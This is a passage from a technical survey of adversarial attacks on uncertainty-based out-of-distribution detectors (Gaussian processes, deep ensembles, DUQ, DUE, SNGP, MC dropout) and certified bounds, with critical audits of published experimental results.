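With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can move the one-dimensional input from 2 to about 1.97, where the variance is still 0.979. With the same budget per value, an attacker can move a CIFAR-10-sized image by an L2 distance of about 1.74. If the image starts at distance 2 from the only training image, the attacker may be able to reduce that distance to 0.26, where the variance is 0.066.

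This best case for the attacker requires the two images to differ by the same amount in every value, about 9.2 colour steps, of which the attack removes 8. If the images instead differ by 0.2 in just 100 values, the distance is still 2, but the same budget reduces it only to 1.69 and leaves the variance at 0.942.

Real images are usually farther apart than this, and a longer length scale compensates. The attack's success then depends on the gap between ID and OOD images. Suppose ℓ = 10, ordinary ID images lie at distance 10 from the training image, and an OOD image lies at 12. The variance is 0.632 for the ID images and 0.763 for the OOD image. Moving the OOD image the full 1.74 toward the training image lowers its variance to 0.651, so a threshold of 0.7 no longer detects it.

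Far from the data, the GP's variance is almost flat, which could stall PGD. But a white-box attacker has the training inputs, because the GP needs them to make predictions, and moving towards the nearest one is a sensible attack even where the numerical gradient is zero.

### Attacks that ignore the uncertainty

In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) tested whether a GP's uncertainty exposes label attacks. They used four two-class problems: spam emails with 57 features, PDF malware with 1,223 binary features, and two pairs of MNIST digits (1 against 9 and 3 against 8). The classifiers used an RBF kernel and the Laplace approximation.

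Grosse and colleagues wrote two white-box attacks for GPs. GPFGS adapts FGSM to follow the gradient of the latent mean. It can ignore the variance because the sign of the latent mean alone decides between two classes, and the variance only pulls the probability towards 0.5. GPJM changes one feature at a time, choosing the one with the largest gradient, until the label flips. They also transferred attacks from other models, including the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

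The detector used clean test data to compute 95% intervals for the latent mean and the variance, and rejected inputs outside them. The table gives the percentage of inputs rejected. The Carlini–Wagner inputs were made by attacking a neural network trained to imitate another GP model.

| Data | Clean | GPFGS, ε = 0.1 | GPFGS, ε = 0.2 | GPFGS, ε = 0.4 | GPJM | Carlini–Wagner L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
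| Spam | 8.1 | 44.6 | 100 | 100 | 96.6 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, 1 against 9 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 32.0 | 100 | 29.8 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, 3 against 8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Malware | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not reported |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that even unoptimised thresholds reject adversarial examples in many scenarios. This holds for large perturbations of spam and of the digits 1 and 9, but not for 3 against 8 or for malware, where the detector rejected fewer attacked inputs than clean ones.

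These rates count every attacked input, including those the GP still classified correctly, so some of the zero rates are harmless. On malware, for example, the GP still classified about 95% of the GPFGS inputs correctly at ε = 0.4. But it misclassified about a third of the GPJM malware inputs and 38% to 47% of the Carlini–Wagner inputs on spam and digits, and the detector accepted all of them.

This failure is partly due to the detector's rule. The latent mean is positive for one class and negative for the other, so an interval that covers both classes also covers zero, where the GP gives both classes equal probability. On 1 against 9, the average absolute value of the latent mean was 3.49 for clean images and 0.18 for the Carlini–Wagner images. With a logistic sigmoid and negligible variance, these correspond to confidences of 0.97 and 0.54. A plain confidence threshold would probably have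 caught many of the images that the detector accepted.

On 3 against 8, the GP's uncertainty can't flag unusual inputs because it is already near its maximum on clean images. The latent mean had the right sign for 94.4% of the clean images, but its average size was only about 10⁻⁸, so every class probability was close to 0.5. A length scale that is too short would have this effect, because every test image would then be far from all the training images.

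Some successful rejections also had little to do with high uncertainty. At ε = 0.4 on the 1-versus-9 task, GPFGS raised the average magnitude of the latent mean to 9.7, so the detector could reject those images because they were classified too confidently. An attacker who stopped earlier would avoid such rejections.

### An attack on the label and the uncertainty together

Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, designed an attack that controls all of these quantities. For an input x, it solves

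minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to confidence(x + δ) > 0.95 and uncertainty(x + δ) ≤ uncertainty(x),

where the confidence is in the wrong class. They call the results high-confidence-low-uncertainty (HCLU) examples. Because a GP's output is smooth, a standard optimiser can solve the problem directly. They fitted GPs on only 750 samples each, using spam, the same two pairs of digits, and two pairs of clothing classes from Fashion-MNIST.

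The attack succeeded on every input tested, although the confidence often ended just short of the target, at about 0.948. The average change per feature was 0.008 on spam, 0.030 on 3 against 8, 0.053 on 1 against 9, and 0.194 on trousers against ankle boots. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.194 is about 50 colour steps. The attack had no fixed limit on the size of its changes, so its 100% success rate doesn't mean that every input had an inconspicuous adversarial version.

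The constraint on uncertainty barely increased the change the attacker had to make to the input. Without it, the average change was 0.006 on spam, 0.029 on 3 against 8 and still 0.053 on 1 against 9. This makes sense for an RBF kernel, because to make the GP confident in the wrong class, the attacker has to move the input towards training inputs of that class, and a GP's variance is low near training inputs of any class.

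Grosse and colleagues were optimistic about detection in 2017 because their attacks either overshot or stopped near the decision boundary, and both leave traces in the latent mean or variance. An HCLU example leaves neither trace. Any upper limit on uncertainty that accepts the original input also accepts the HCLU version, and the HCLU version's confidence corresponds to a latent mean of roughly 3, which is ordinary for a clean image in the 2017 experiment on 1 against 9. Grosse and colleagues had anticipated the difficulty, noting that their detector still had to face adaptive attackers and that Carlini–Wagner L2 attacks were hard to detect.

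Grosse and colleagues also found that HCLU examples made on a GP fooled Bayesian neural networks, often with low uncertainty. They conclude that such uncertainty measures cannot serve as a defence. The experiments support this for thresholds on confidence and variance. (A related study, *Killing four birds with one Gaussian process* (2018), looks at how different test-time attacks relate to one another.)

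### A bound on the functions a GP considers plausible

Other researchers computed bounds that hold for every perturbation in a region. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, consider a function f drawn at random from the trained GP. They bound the probability that f falls by more than δ somewhere in a region T around a test input x\*. (Here δ is the size of the fall, not a perturbation.)

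The word "somewhere" makes the problem hard. In their example, ten independent points are each safe with probability 0.85, but all ten are safe with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.197. A region contains infinitely many points, so they use an inequality for the maximum of a Gaussian process:

P(f falls by more than δ somewhere in T) ≤ exp(−η²/(2ξ)).

The quantity ξ is the largest variance of f(x\*) − f(x) for any x in T. The quantity η is δ minus both the largest fall in the posterior mean and a term that bounds the average maximum of the random fluctuations. For example, if δ is 0.5 and both subtracted terms are 0.1, then η = 0.3. With ξ = 0.01, the probability is at most 0.011. With ξ = 0.04, the bound weakens to 0.32.

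The bound applies only if η is positive. Other things being equal, the fluctuation term grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of dimensions, so it can be as large as δ on high-dimensional inputs.

Cardelli and colleagues applied the method to MNIST with a kernel that corresponds to an infinitely wide ReLU network. They trained the GPs on 100 to 2,000 images, reaching accuracies of 77% to 95%. To keep the computation manageable, they let the attacker change only one patch of an image at a time, by up to 0.05 or 0.15 per pixel. The image-analysis algorithm SIFT selected the patches. Patches with similar bounds at 0.05 could have very different bounds at 0.15, and the patches that SIFT ranked as most prominent were not consistently the least robust.

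They also measured the highest variance an attacker could reach within a patch, divided by the variance at the original image. This ratio rose with the number of training images. It fell quickly and then levelled off as they added layers to the corresponding network. They infer that a variance threshold detects adversarial examples better with more data and worse with deeper architectures.

The maximum variance does not support that conclusion, though. An attacker who wants a misclassified image to pass looks for a wrong label at low variance, as the HCLU attack does, and a high maximum elsewhere in the region does not prevent this. The maximum matters when the attacker wants the detector to reject an ID image. A higher ratio makes that attack easier, because the attacker can push the variance further above its normal level.

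### Bounds on the class probability

Patanè and colleagues bound the GP's actual decision instead of randomly drawn functions. They find guaranteed lower and upper limits on the class probability that hold for every input in a box around a test point. An earlier version, *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (2019), covered only the probit sigmoid and the RBF kernel. Smith and colleagues also published bounds for two-class GPs in 2019, but these covered changes to only a limited number of features and used only the latent mean.

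The method first encloses each kernel value, which is a function of the distance between x and one training input, between two straight lines that are valid throughout the box. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of kernel values, so weighted sums of the appropriate lines give limits on the mean. Standard software can find an upper limit on the variance by solving a convex quadratic optimisation problem. Finding the exact minimum variance is NP-hard, so the method solves an easier problem whose answer is never above the true minimum.

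The limits on the mean and variance then give limits on the probability. Suppose the mean lies between 0.5 and 1.5 in the box and the variance between 0.2 and 0.8. The lowest possible probability is then Φ(0.5/√1.8), or 0.645, by the probit formula above. This exceeds 0.5, so no perturbation in the box can change the label.

This limit may be too pessimistic, because the lowest mean and the highest variance may occur at different points. The algorithm therefore splits the box in half along a randomly chosen dimension and repeats the calculation in each half. If the mean in one half is at least 0.5 and the variance at most 0.4, the limit there is 0.664. If the mean in the other half is at least 1.0 and the variance at most 0.8, the limit there is 0.772. The limit for the whole box rises to 0.664, the lower of the two.

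The true minimum cannot exceed the GP's value at any point in the box. The algorithm keeps splitting the box with the lowest limit until the gap between this value and the guaranteed limit is small (0.01 in most experiments). Patanè and colleagues prove that this happens after finitely many steps. If the user stops early, the limits are still valid but looser.

The number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Splitting every dimension once produces 1,024 boxes for 10 dimensions and about 10⁹²⁵ for 3,072, although the algorithm can often skip most of them. The quadratic problem has d + 2N + Nd variables for d dimensions and N training inputs. This is about 12,000 for d = 10 and N = 1,000, and about 154 million for the whole CIFAR-10 training set. With more than two classes, the guarantee needs a grid that grows exponentially with the number of classes, with on the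 order of 10⁶ cells for three classes and 10²⁰ for ten at a tolerance of 0.01.

The experiments stayed far below these sizes. Patanè and colleagues used a two-dimensional synthetic dataset, spam data reduced to 11 features, and MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. On the images, the attacker could change only the parts that SIFT selected, which were ten pixels in the examples shown. Most GPs had 1,000 training inputs and two or three classes. Sparse GPs, which summarise the training set with fewer points, used up to 7,500 training inputs and 100 to 500 summary points.

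These bounds exposed weaknesses in the GPFGS attack. Patanè and colleagues used them to prove that adversarial examples existed near all four test points they examined, one from each of four datasets. GPFGS missed those near the synthetic and MNIST points and underestimated the worst case on Fashion-MNIST. Near the synthetic point, the gradient led away from the decision boundary, so allowing larger perturbations didn't help. Four points are too few to estimate how often GPFGS fails, but these failures are a reason not to treat a GP's resistance to GPFGS in the 2017 experiments as robustness.

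The same method showed that GPs trained with EP were about five times as robust as those trained with the Laplace approximation, both on the synthetic data and on MNIST. The measure of robustness was the difference between the highest and lowest class probability within the box, where smaller is better. A GP whose probabilities barely move from 0.5 also scores well, so a small difference is reassuring only if the GP is also confident on clean inputs. For example, the 2017 classifier for 3 against 8, with latent means near 10⁻⁸, would score as almost perfectly robust.

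### From perturbed ID inputs to new classes

Grosse, Cardelli, Patanè and their colleagues perturbed inputs from the GPs' training distributions, and none of their experiments involved semantic shift. The attacks therefore show that variance does not reliably reveal label attacks, and the bounds limit how far an attacker can change the prediction for an ID input. Neither result directly measures whether an attacker can make an unknown class pass as a known one.

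The variance bounds could be used to answer that question, because their proofs don't require the box to surround an ID input. If the lower limit on the variance around an OOD image is above the detector's threshold, no perturbation in the box can make the detector accept the image. If the upper limit around an ID image is below the threshold, no perturbation in the box can make the detector reject it. Certifying OOD images is harder than certifying ID images, because the lower limit comes from the NP-hard problem and the upper limit from the convex one.

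For an exact GP with an RBF kernel, a cruder bound avoids the search altogether. Suppose an OOD image lies at distance r or more from every training image and the attacker can move it by at most m. Every training image is then still at least r − m away, so no kernel value exceeds exp(−(r − m)²/(2ℓ²)). The largest eigenvalue of (K + σ²I)⁻¹ is at most 1/σ², and it follows that

v(x + δ) ≥ 1 − (N/σ²) · exp(−(r − m)²/ℓ²).

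With N = 1,000, σ² = 0.1, ℓ = 5 and m = 1.74, the variance provably stays above 0.9 if r is at least 18.7. Unlike the RBF-network bound of Hein and colleagues, this bound includes the attacker's budget, and it holds in any number of dimensions.

The guarantee is useful only if ordinary ID images lie much closer to the training data. With the same settings, one training image within a distance of about 7.4 is enough to bring the variance below 0.9. Images whose nearest training image lies between 7.4 and 18.7 away have no guarantee of either kind. If new photographs of known classes are as far from the training images as photographs of unknown classes, pixel distance can't separate them even without an attack. DUE and SNGP instead measure distance between learned features. The guarantee then no longer holds, because a small change in pixels can cause a large change in features.

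## Attack experiments on deep ensembles and on networks with kernel or Gaussian-process outputs

Like Gaussian processes, DUQ, DUE and SNGP use distance to estimate uncertainty, but they measure it between features that a neural network has learned. Deep ensembles instead use disagreement between separately trained networks. Researchers have attacked all four, but the attacks differ, so the models are hard to rank.

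### How the four models compute uncertainty

The members of a deep ensemble train on the same data from different random starting weights. They usually agree on a familiar image, but on an OOD image they may be confident in different classes. Suppose three of five members give "truck" a probability of 0.96 and the other two give it 0.02. The average is 0.58, so a detector that requires 0.9 rejects the image. Even one member that gives "truck" a probability near zero is enough for rejection, because the average then can't exceed about 0.8. The attacker therefore needs one perturbation that works on every member.

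Attacking all members of an ensemble at once is harder than attacking one, and how much harder depends on how similar the members' gradients are. In a linear approximation with unrelated gradients of similar size, a single sign step on the sum of M gradients raises each member's output by about 1/√M as much as a separate attack on that member would, or about 45% as much for five members. Networks trained on the same data tend to have related gradients, so the real reduction is probably smaller.

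DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), which van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), removes the softmax layer and gives every class c a centroid e_c in feature space. The score of the class, as *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) writes it, is

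K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)),

where f(x) is the feature vector, W_c a learned matrix, n the number of values in the centroid and σ a length scale. DUQ predicts the class with the largest score. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) defines its uncertainty as one minus that score. With σ = 1, a root-mean-square distance of 0.46 from the centroid gives a score of 0.90, and a distance of 2 gives 0.14. During training, each centroid follows a running average of the features of its class.

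*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort et al., 2021) describes DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), which puts a Gaussian process on the learned features. A small set of inducing points summarises the training data, and the model averages samples from the process to get class probabilities.

SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) replaces the last layer with a different approximation to a Gaussian process, built from random features, and outputs a normal distribution over the logits. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), SNGP by default rescales the logits using the variance v and then applies the softmax. The usual rescaling divides the logits by √(1 + πv/8). Suppose there are ten logits and the largest exceeds each of the others by 6. The confidence is 0.98 if v = 0 but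 only 0.45 if v = 20. An attacker can raise it from 0.45 to 0.95 by reducing v to 1, or to 0.98 by leaving v at 20 and tripling the largest logit's lead.

These models work well on unperturbed images. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), an SNGP model trained on CIFAR-10 has an AUROC of 0.999 at detecting random noise and 0.959 at detecting images of textures. DUQ is harder to train, and in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) it initially failed to reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a larger network.

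### Feature collapse and the limits of distance

Training a feature extractor only to separate known classes does not require it to give unknown classes different features. If it separates trucks from birds by straight edges, a house number with straight edges may get the same features as a truck. This is called feature collapse. A kernel or Gaussian process on top of the extractor cannot then tell the two images apart, because it receives identical features for both.

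DUE and SNGP try to prevent collapse by limiting how much the extractor h can shrink or stretch distances:

a·‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ b·‖x − x′‖.

The lower limit a keeps the features of different inputs apart. The upper limit b is meant to keep the features smooth, and it also limits an attacker, since a perturbation of L2 norm m moves the features by at most b·m. If an OOD image's features are a distance D from the nearest features that the detector accepts, the image is safe as long as b·m is less than D. Good results on clean OOD images show that D is usually positive, but not that it is larger than b·m.

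Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer's weights can stretch a vector. It is used with residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. If g never stretches distances by more than c, with c below 1, the block keeps all distances within factors of 1 − c and 1 + c. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) sets the bound on the spectral norm to 0.9. With c = 0.9, eight blocks together keep distances within factors of a = 10⁻⁸ and b = 1.9⁸, or about 170. A perturbation budget of 0.016 per value allows an L2 norm of 0.89 on a CIFAR-10-sized image, so the features could move by as much as 151. Most directions stretch far less, but an attacker searches for those that stretch most.

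Tighter limits, with a and b both close to 1, make the features nearly reproduce pixel distances, which separate known from unknown photographs poorly. To classify well, the extractor must stretch some differences and shrink others, and the attacker can use the stretched directions. A strict lower limit is also impossible for many networks. ResNet-18 normally ends in 512 features, and no continuous function can map every image with 3,072 values to a different point in a space of 512 dimensions.

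DUQ uses a penalty to keep the gradient norm of the summed class scores close to 1. The penalty applies only to inputs seen in training, so there is no guarantee for out-of-distribution inputs such as images of house numbers. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* replaces the penalty with a network whose architecture limits its sensitivity.

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), Mukhoti and colleagues question whether the special output layers are necessary. Their method, DDU, regularises the features in the same way, then fits a Gaussian density to each class. It outperforms DUQ and SNGP on several clean OOD benchmarks. An attacker would have to move the features into a dense region, as the attacks on the Mahalanobis detector and PostNet did.

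### Raising the model's confidence in its own prediction

Zeng and colleagues used the same attack on all four models. It starts from an unmodified OOD image, takes the model's most probable class ŷ, and runs ten steps of PGD to lower a loss such as −log p_ŷ(x′).

Targeting ŷ, which the model already favours, keeps the path short because the attacker doesn't have to cross a decision boundary. Sehwag and colleagues had to cross one because they picked a random class. DUE's random samples would normally block the gradient, so Zeng and colleagues use the reparametrisation trick. It writes each sample as a mean plus a standard deviation times fixed noise, which lets the gradient pass through the mean and the standard deviation.

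The experiments used small LeNet-5 networks trained on MNIST and tested on NotMNIST, which contains the letters A to J in various fonts. For colour images, they used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. The confidence threshold was 0.9. The table gives the share of OOD images rejected at each attack budget. The SVHN budgets correspond to about 4, 8 and 16 colour steps.

| Model | NotMNIST, no attack | NotMNIST, 0.1 | NotMNIST, 0.3 | SVHN, no attack | SVHN, 0.016 | SVHN, 0.031 | SVHN, 0.063 |
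|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.43 or 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Ensemble, adversarial training at smaller radius | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Ensemble, adversarial training at larger radius | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| DUQ | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| DUE | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
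| SNGP | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

(The paper gives two values, 0.43 and 0.39, for the plain ensemble on SVHN at 0.016. The entropy is 0.34 in both places, so one of the rejection rates is probably a misprint.)

SNGP failed on both datasets. At the smallest SVHN budget, its rejection rate fell from 0.90 to 0.02 and its average entropy from 1.04 to 0.04. Spectral normalisation evidently did not stop the attack from making SVHN images look in-distribution. DUE did even worse than SNGP on the letters, where its rejection rate fell from 0.69 to 0.01, but on SVHN the rate only fell from 0.95 to 0.81. DUQ remained fairly robust at the smallest budgets but failed on SVHN at a budget of 0.031.

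### Why the table does not rank the models

The low rejection rates in the table are informative, while the high ones may only mean that the attack was weak.

Zeng and colleagues attacked DUQ, DUE and SNGP with ten steps but the ensembles with only one, so comparing the two groups is unfair. They had trained some of the ensembles on FGSM examples and used a single step on all the ensembles for what they call a fair comparison. Feng and colleagues found that the difference between single-step and multi-step attacks matters for Bayesian neural networks on MNIST, where PGD defeated detection but FGSM did not push uncertainty below its level on clean images.

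The plain ensemble's results on SVHN show how poor the single-step attack was. The ensemble's rejection rate rose to 0.59 and then 0.76 as the budget grew, so the two larger attacks made it reject more images than it did without an attack. An attacker with a larger budget could have reused the smaller perturbations, so the worst-case rejection rate at a budget of 0.063 is at most 0.43, or 0.39 if the other figure is correct. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the best ε lies in a different range for each dataset. A likelier explanation is that the single step overshot, since FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full budget.

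DUE's results on SVHN look suspicious for a similar reason. Its rejection rate stayed between 0.80 and 0.82 while the attack budget quadrupled, whereas real robustness would normally weaken as the budget grows. Average entropy fell slightly, from 1.05 to 0.93, so the attack had some effect, but ten steps with noisy gradients may have been too few. A better test would use many more steps and random starts, and would average DUE's predictions over many samples before taking the gradient. Another option is to pull the image's features towards those of a CIFAR-10 image. Without such tests, it is unclear whether DUE is robust on SVHN or the attack was too weak.

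The tables also omit rejection rates for ID images, so readers cannot tell how useful each detector was before the attack. The plain ensemble accepted 47% of unmodified house numbers at this threshold, while DUQ rejected all of them. DUQ may have been a better detector or just less confident on all images, including those from CIFAR-10. A fairer comparison would set each model's threshold so that 95% of ID images pass.

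DUQ's class scores are not probabilities, so Zeng and colleagues normalised them before applying the threshold. If they did this by dividing each score by the sum of all ten, they discarded the distance that DUQ is supposed to measure, and their DUQ results are for a different detector from the one in the DUQ paper. For example, an image far from every centroid might score 0.001 for one class and 0.000001 for each of the other nine. Its normalised confidence is 0.99, so the detector accepts it. An image close to a centroid, with a score of 0.9 for that class and 0.02 for each of the others, has a confidence of 0.83, so the detector rejects it. The threshold on class probability also does not test how well the variance of DUE or SNGP would work as a score of its own.

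At this threshold, small perturbations made SNGP accept nearly all OOD images on SVHN and most on NotMNIST, and made DUE accept nearly all on NotMNIST. With normalised scores, DUQ failed on SVHN at the usual budget of 8/255. The results do not support ranking ensembles above the other models. Nor do they support ranking DUE above SNGP in general, since DUE did better than SNGP on one dataset pair and worse on the other.

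### Attacks on in-distribution confidence

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attacked ensembles on in-distribution images from ImageNet. Their method, ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation), leaves every predicted label unchanged. It takes one gradient-sign step that lowers the ensemble's confidence if the prediction is correct and raises it if the prediction is wrong. If the step would change the label, ACE halves it and tries again, up to 15 times. The attacker needs to know the correct label or have another model that can guess it.

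Lowering the network's confidence makes in-distribution images look out-of-distribution, while raising it helps misclassified images pass a detector. Neither change affects accuracy, so an operator who monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack.

Galil and El-Yaniv measured the damage with the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), where lower values are better. To compute it, the model answers only the images on which it is most confident, and its error rate on them is averaged over all possible shares of images answered. Random confidence gives an AURC equal to the overall error rate e. The worst possible ranking, in which every mistake has higher confidence than every correct answer, gives e·(1 − ln e). The table shows AURC × 1000 for white-box attacks on ResNet50 networks, with the worst possible value calculated from each model's accuracy.

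| Model | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | Random | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 69.9 | 269.0 | 555.4 | 240 | 582 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 65.3 | 176.9 | 533.4 | 228 | 565 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 63.8 | 154.8 | 523.3 | 224 | 559 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 63.0 | 133.7 | 510.5 | 222 | 556 |

Larger ensembles resisted better, but mainly at a perturbation budget of 0.0005. At that budget, the single network's confidence ranked its answers worse than random, while the ensemble of ten still ranked its answers usefully. The budget is about an eighth of one colour step, so rounding the image to ordinary 8-bit values would erase the perturbation. At 0.005, a little over one colour step, all four models were close to the worst possible ranking.

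Training ensemble members separately gives limited protection because perturbations transfer between networks. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked a five-member ResNet50 ensemble with gradients computed only on substitute models. At a budget of 0.005, AURC × 1000 rose from 63.8 to 279.1 when the substitutes were other ResNet50 networks, and to 182.1 when they had different architectures. Given this transfer to networks not used to build the perturbation, it is unsurprising that one perturbation can work on all the members at once.

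They also attacked Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout), which randomly switches off units during repeated passes through a network and uses the spread of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty. On MobileNetV2 with variance as the uncertainty score, attacking the variance directly raised AURC × 1000 from about 120 to 453 at a budget of 0.005. Attacking the softmax confidence with dropout switched off raised it to 624. The most direct attack on a score is therefore not always the strongest, and a defence that withstands it may still fail against another.

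### Are ensembles more or less robust than dropout?

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) attacked five-member ensembles, MC dropout and DUQ on CIFAR-10. They found that the ensembles were the least robust and MC dropout the most robust.

They compared two attacks that lower uncertainty. The minimum variance attack makes the separate predictions agree. The stabilising attack (STAB) raises the average probability of the class the model already predicts, which is essentially the same objective Zeng and colleagues used. STAB worked better overall, in line with Galil and El-Yaniv's results on dropout, probably because predictions can agree without being confident.

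Both attacks ran for 150 steps, so their search was much stronger than in the ensemble experiments of Zeng and colleagues. On ID images at 8/255, the attacks reduced the ensemble's variance to about 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻⁴ for networks trained with dropout, although the two had started at comparable levels.

This result need not contradict Galil and El-Yaniv, who compared ensembles with a single network. A simple explanation is that the ensemble's five members are fixed, so a white-box attacker optimises the perturbation against exactly the networks used in the test, while dropout draws new random networks each time. Ledda and colleagues used 30 draws in the attack and 100 in the test, so some variance was bound to remain.

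A detector depends less on the absolute variance than on whether OOD images have more variance than ID images. Ledda and colleagues tested this on a mixture of 600 CIFAR-10 images (ID) and 900 CIFAR-100 images (OOD), perturbing only the OOD images. As the perturbation budget grew, the ensemble and the dropout models began to reject ID images before OOD ones. They suggest that a larger ensemble might be more robust. Galil and El-Yaniv's ImageNet results also suggest this, though the benefit in those results nearly vanished at a budget of 0.005.

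Ledda and colleagues' attack on DUQ was much weaker. It took ten steps of 0.001, so no pixel value could change by more than 0.01, or about 2.6 colour levels, even when the nominal budget was 8 levels. Detection quality fell quickly at small budgets and then levelled off, as it had to once the budget exceeded what the steps could reach. Ledda and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that DUQ may assign OOD images such high uncertainty that an attacker struggles to move them close to a centroid. This is less plausible given that DUQ's rejection rate on SVHN fell from 0.72 to 0.13 when Zeng and colleagues doubled the budget to 0.031, although their normalised scores are not quite the same detector.

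### Longer attacks on adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training seemed to help the ensembles of Zeng and colleagues, but the group used the same kind of single-step attack for training and testing. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) ran 150 steps of PGD against 23 adversarially trained networks from the RobustBench collection. They used single deterministic networks, with entropy as the uncertainty score, because robust models with a proper measure of epistemic uncertainty are hard to find.

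They also offer a theoretical reason why adversarial training makes a network less confident. Suppose an ideal two-class network would give the first class its true probability z, and an attacker can shift the network's output by β in either direction. The output α that minimises the expected loss under attack is then

α = z − β(2z − 1).

With z = 0.95 and β = 0.1, the network outputs 0.86, so a detector that requires 0.9 rejects an ID image that it would otherwise have accepted. The derivation assumes two classes, unlimited data and an attacker of fixed strength, so it indicates a tendency rather than its exact size. This tendency is consistent with the results for the ensembles of Zeng and colleagues, whose rejection rate on clean SVHN images rose from 0.53 to as much as 0.98 after adversarial training. Some of that increase may have come with more rejections of CIFAR-10 images, but they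 did not measure those rejections.

A network can also appear robust because its confidence is low. One measure in the 2024 experiments was the gap between the highest and lowest entropy that the attacker could reach on an image. A ResNet-18 with some of the highest entropy on clean images had the second-smallest average gap on CIFAR-10, although it ranked only 13th of 15 for robust accuracy. The network with the smallest gap has an architecture known to obscure gradients, and Ledda and colleagues marked its result as unreliable.

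For six of the CIFAR-10 networks, they also attacked OOD images directly, using 800 images from ten CIFAR-100 classes that resemble those of CIFAR-10, and 800 MNIST digits. With the CIFAR-100 images, five networks had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.84 without an attack and 0.64 to 0.68 at a budget of 8/255. The sixth network's AUROC fell from 0.840 to 0.348. At the same budget, Stoica and colleagues had measured an AUROC of 0.038 for softmax confidence on an ordinary ResNet-18, so adversarial training probably helps, although the OOD images and networks differed.

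The same five networks did worse on MNIST even without an attack. Their AUROCs were between 0.60 and 0.78, which is poor for a detector that only has to tell handwritten digits from photographs. The attack lowered these by 0.03 to 0.09. The sixth network, which had failed on the perturbed CIFAR-100 images, was the best on MNIST, with an AUROC of 0.943 before the attack and 0.914 after it. A detector's robustness on one kind of OOD image is therefore a poor guide to its robustness on another, even under the same attack.

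## Audits of published robustness claims

A failed attack is weak evidence that a detector is robust, because a faulty attack can fail even when the detector is vulnerable. Some weak attacks can be recognised from the published results. In the experiments of Zeng and colleagues, for example, the rejection rate rose with the attack budget. Other mistakes are visible only in the code. Several researchers have therefore retested published defences with stronger or corrected attacks, and most of the claimed robustness disappeared.

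### A dropout detector and two attempts to break it

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, proposed using MC dropout to detect label attacks. They run an image through the network 50 times, with different units switched off each time, and measure how much the probability vectors p₁, …, p_T vary:

U(x) = average of ‖pₜ‖² − ‖average of pₜ‖².

U is 0 if every pass gives the same answer, and 0.5 if half the passes are certain of "cat" and half of "dog". Combining U with an estimate of how dense the training data are around the image's features gave a detector with an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST and 0.855 on CIFAR-10.

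Their results already suggested that the dropout score could be unreliable. They used the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without a random start. Uncertainty rose for 83.4% of CIFAR-10 images when BIM stopped as soon as the label changed, but for only 4.0% when it ran well past that point. The combined detector still caught the images from the longer attack, because the density estimate fell for nearly all of them.

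Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors, including both of Feinman and colleagues' scores. Their attack minimises the L2 size of the perturbation plus a constant c times a loss computed from the logits. It did not target the density estimate, but the estimate still failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the attacked images had a higher density than the originals. The dropout score did much better, catching 95% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images and 75% of those from MNIST.

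Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack on the dropout score. They added an eleventh class, "adversarial", whose logit exceeds the others whenever U is above the threshold, and ran their usual attack on the combined model. The detector still caught 60% of the images, which on its own would have suggested that it was partly robust.

They traced the failure to the loss function. The score U depends on probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single value of c balanced U against the size of the perturbation. In their next attempt, they removed U from the loss. They drew several dropout networks, fixed which units were off in each, and perturbed the input to push all of them towards the same wrong class. If every network agrees, U is automatically small. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

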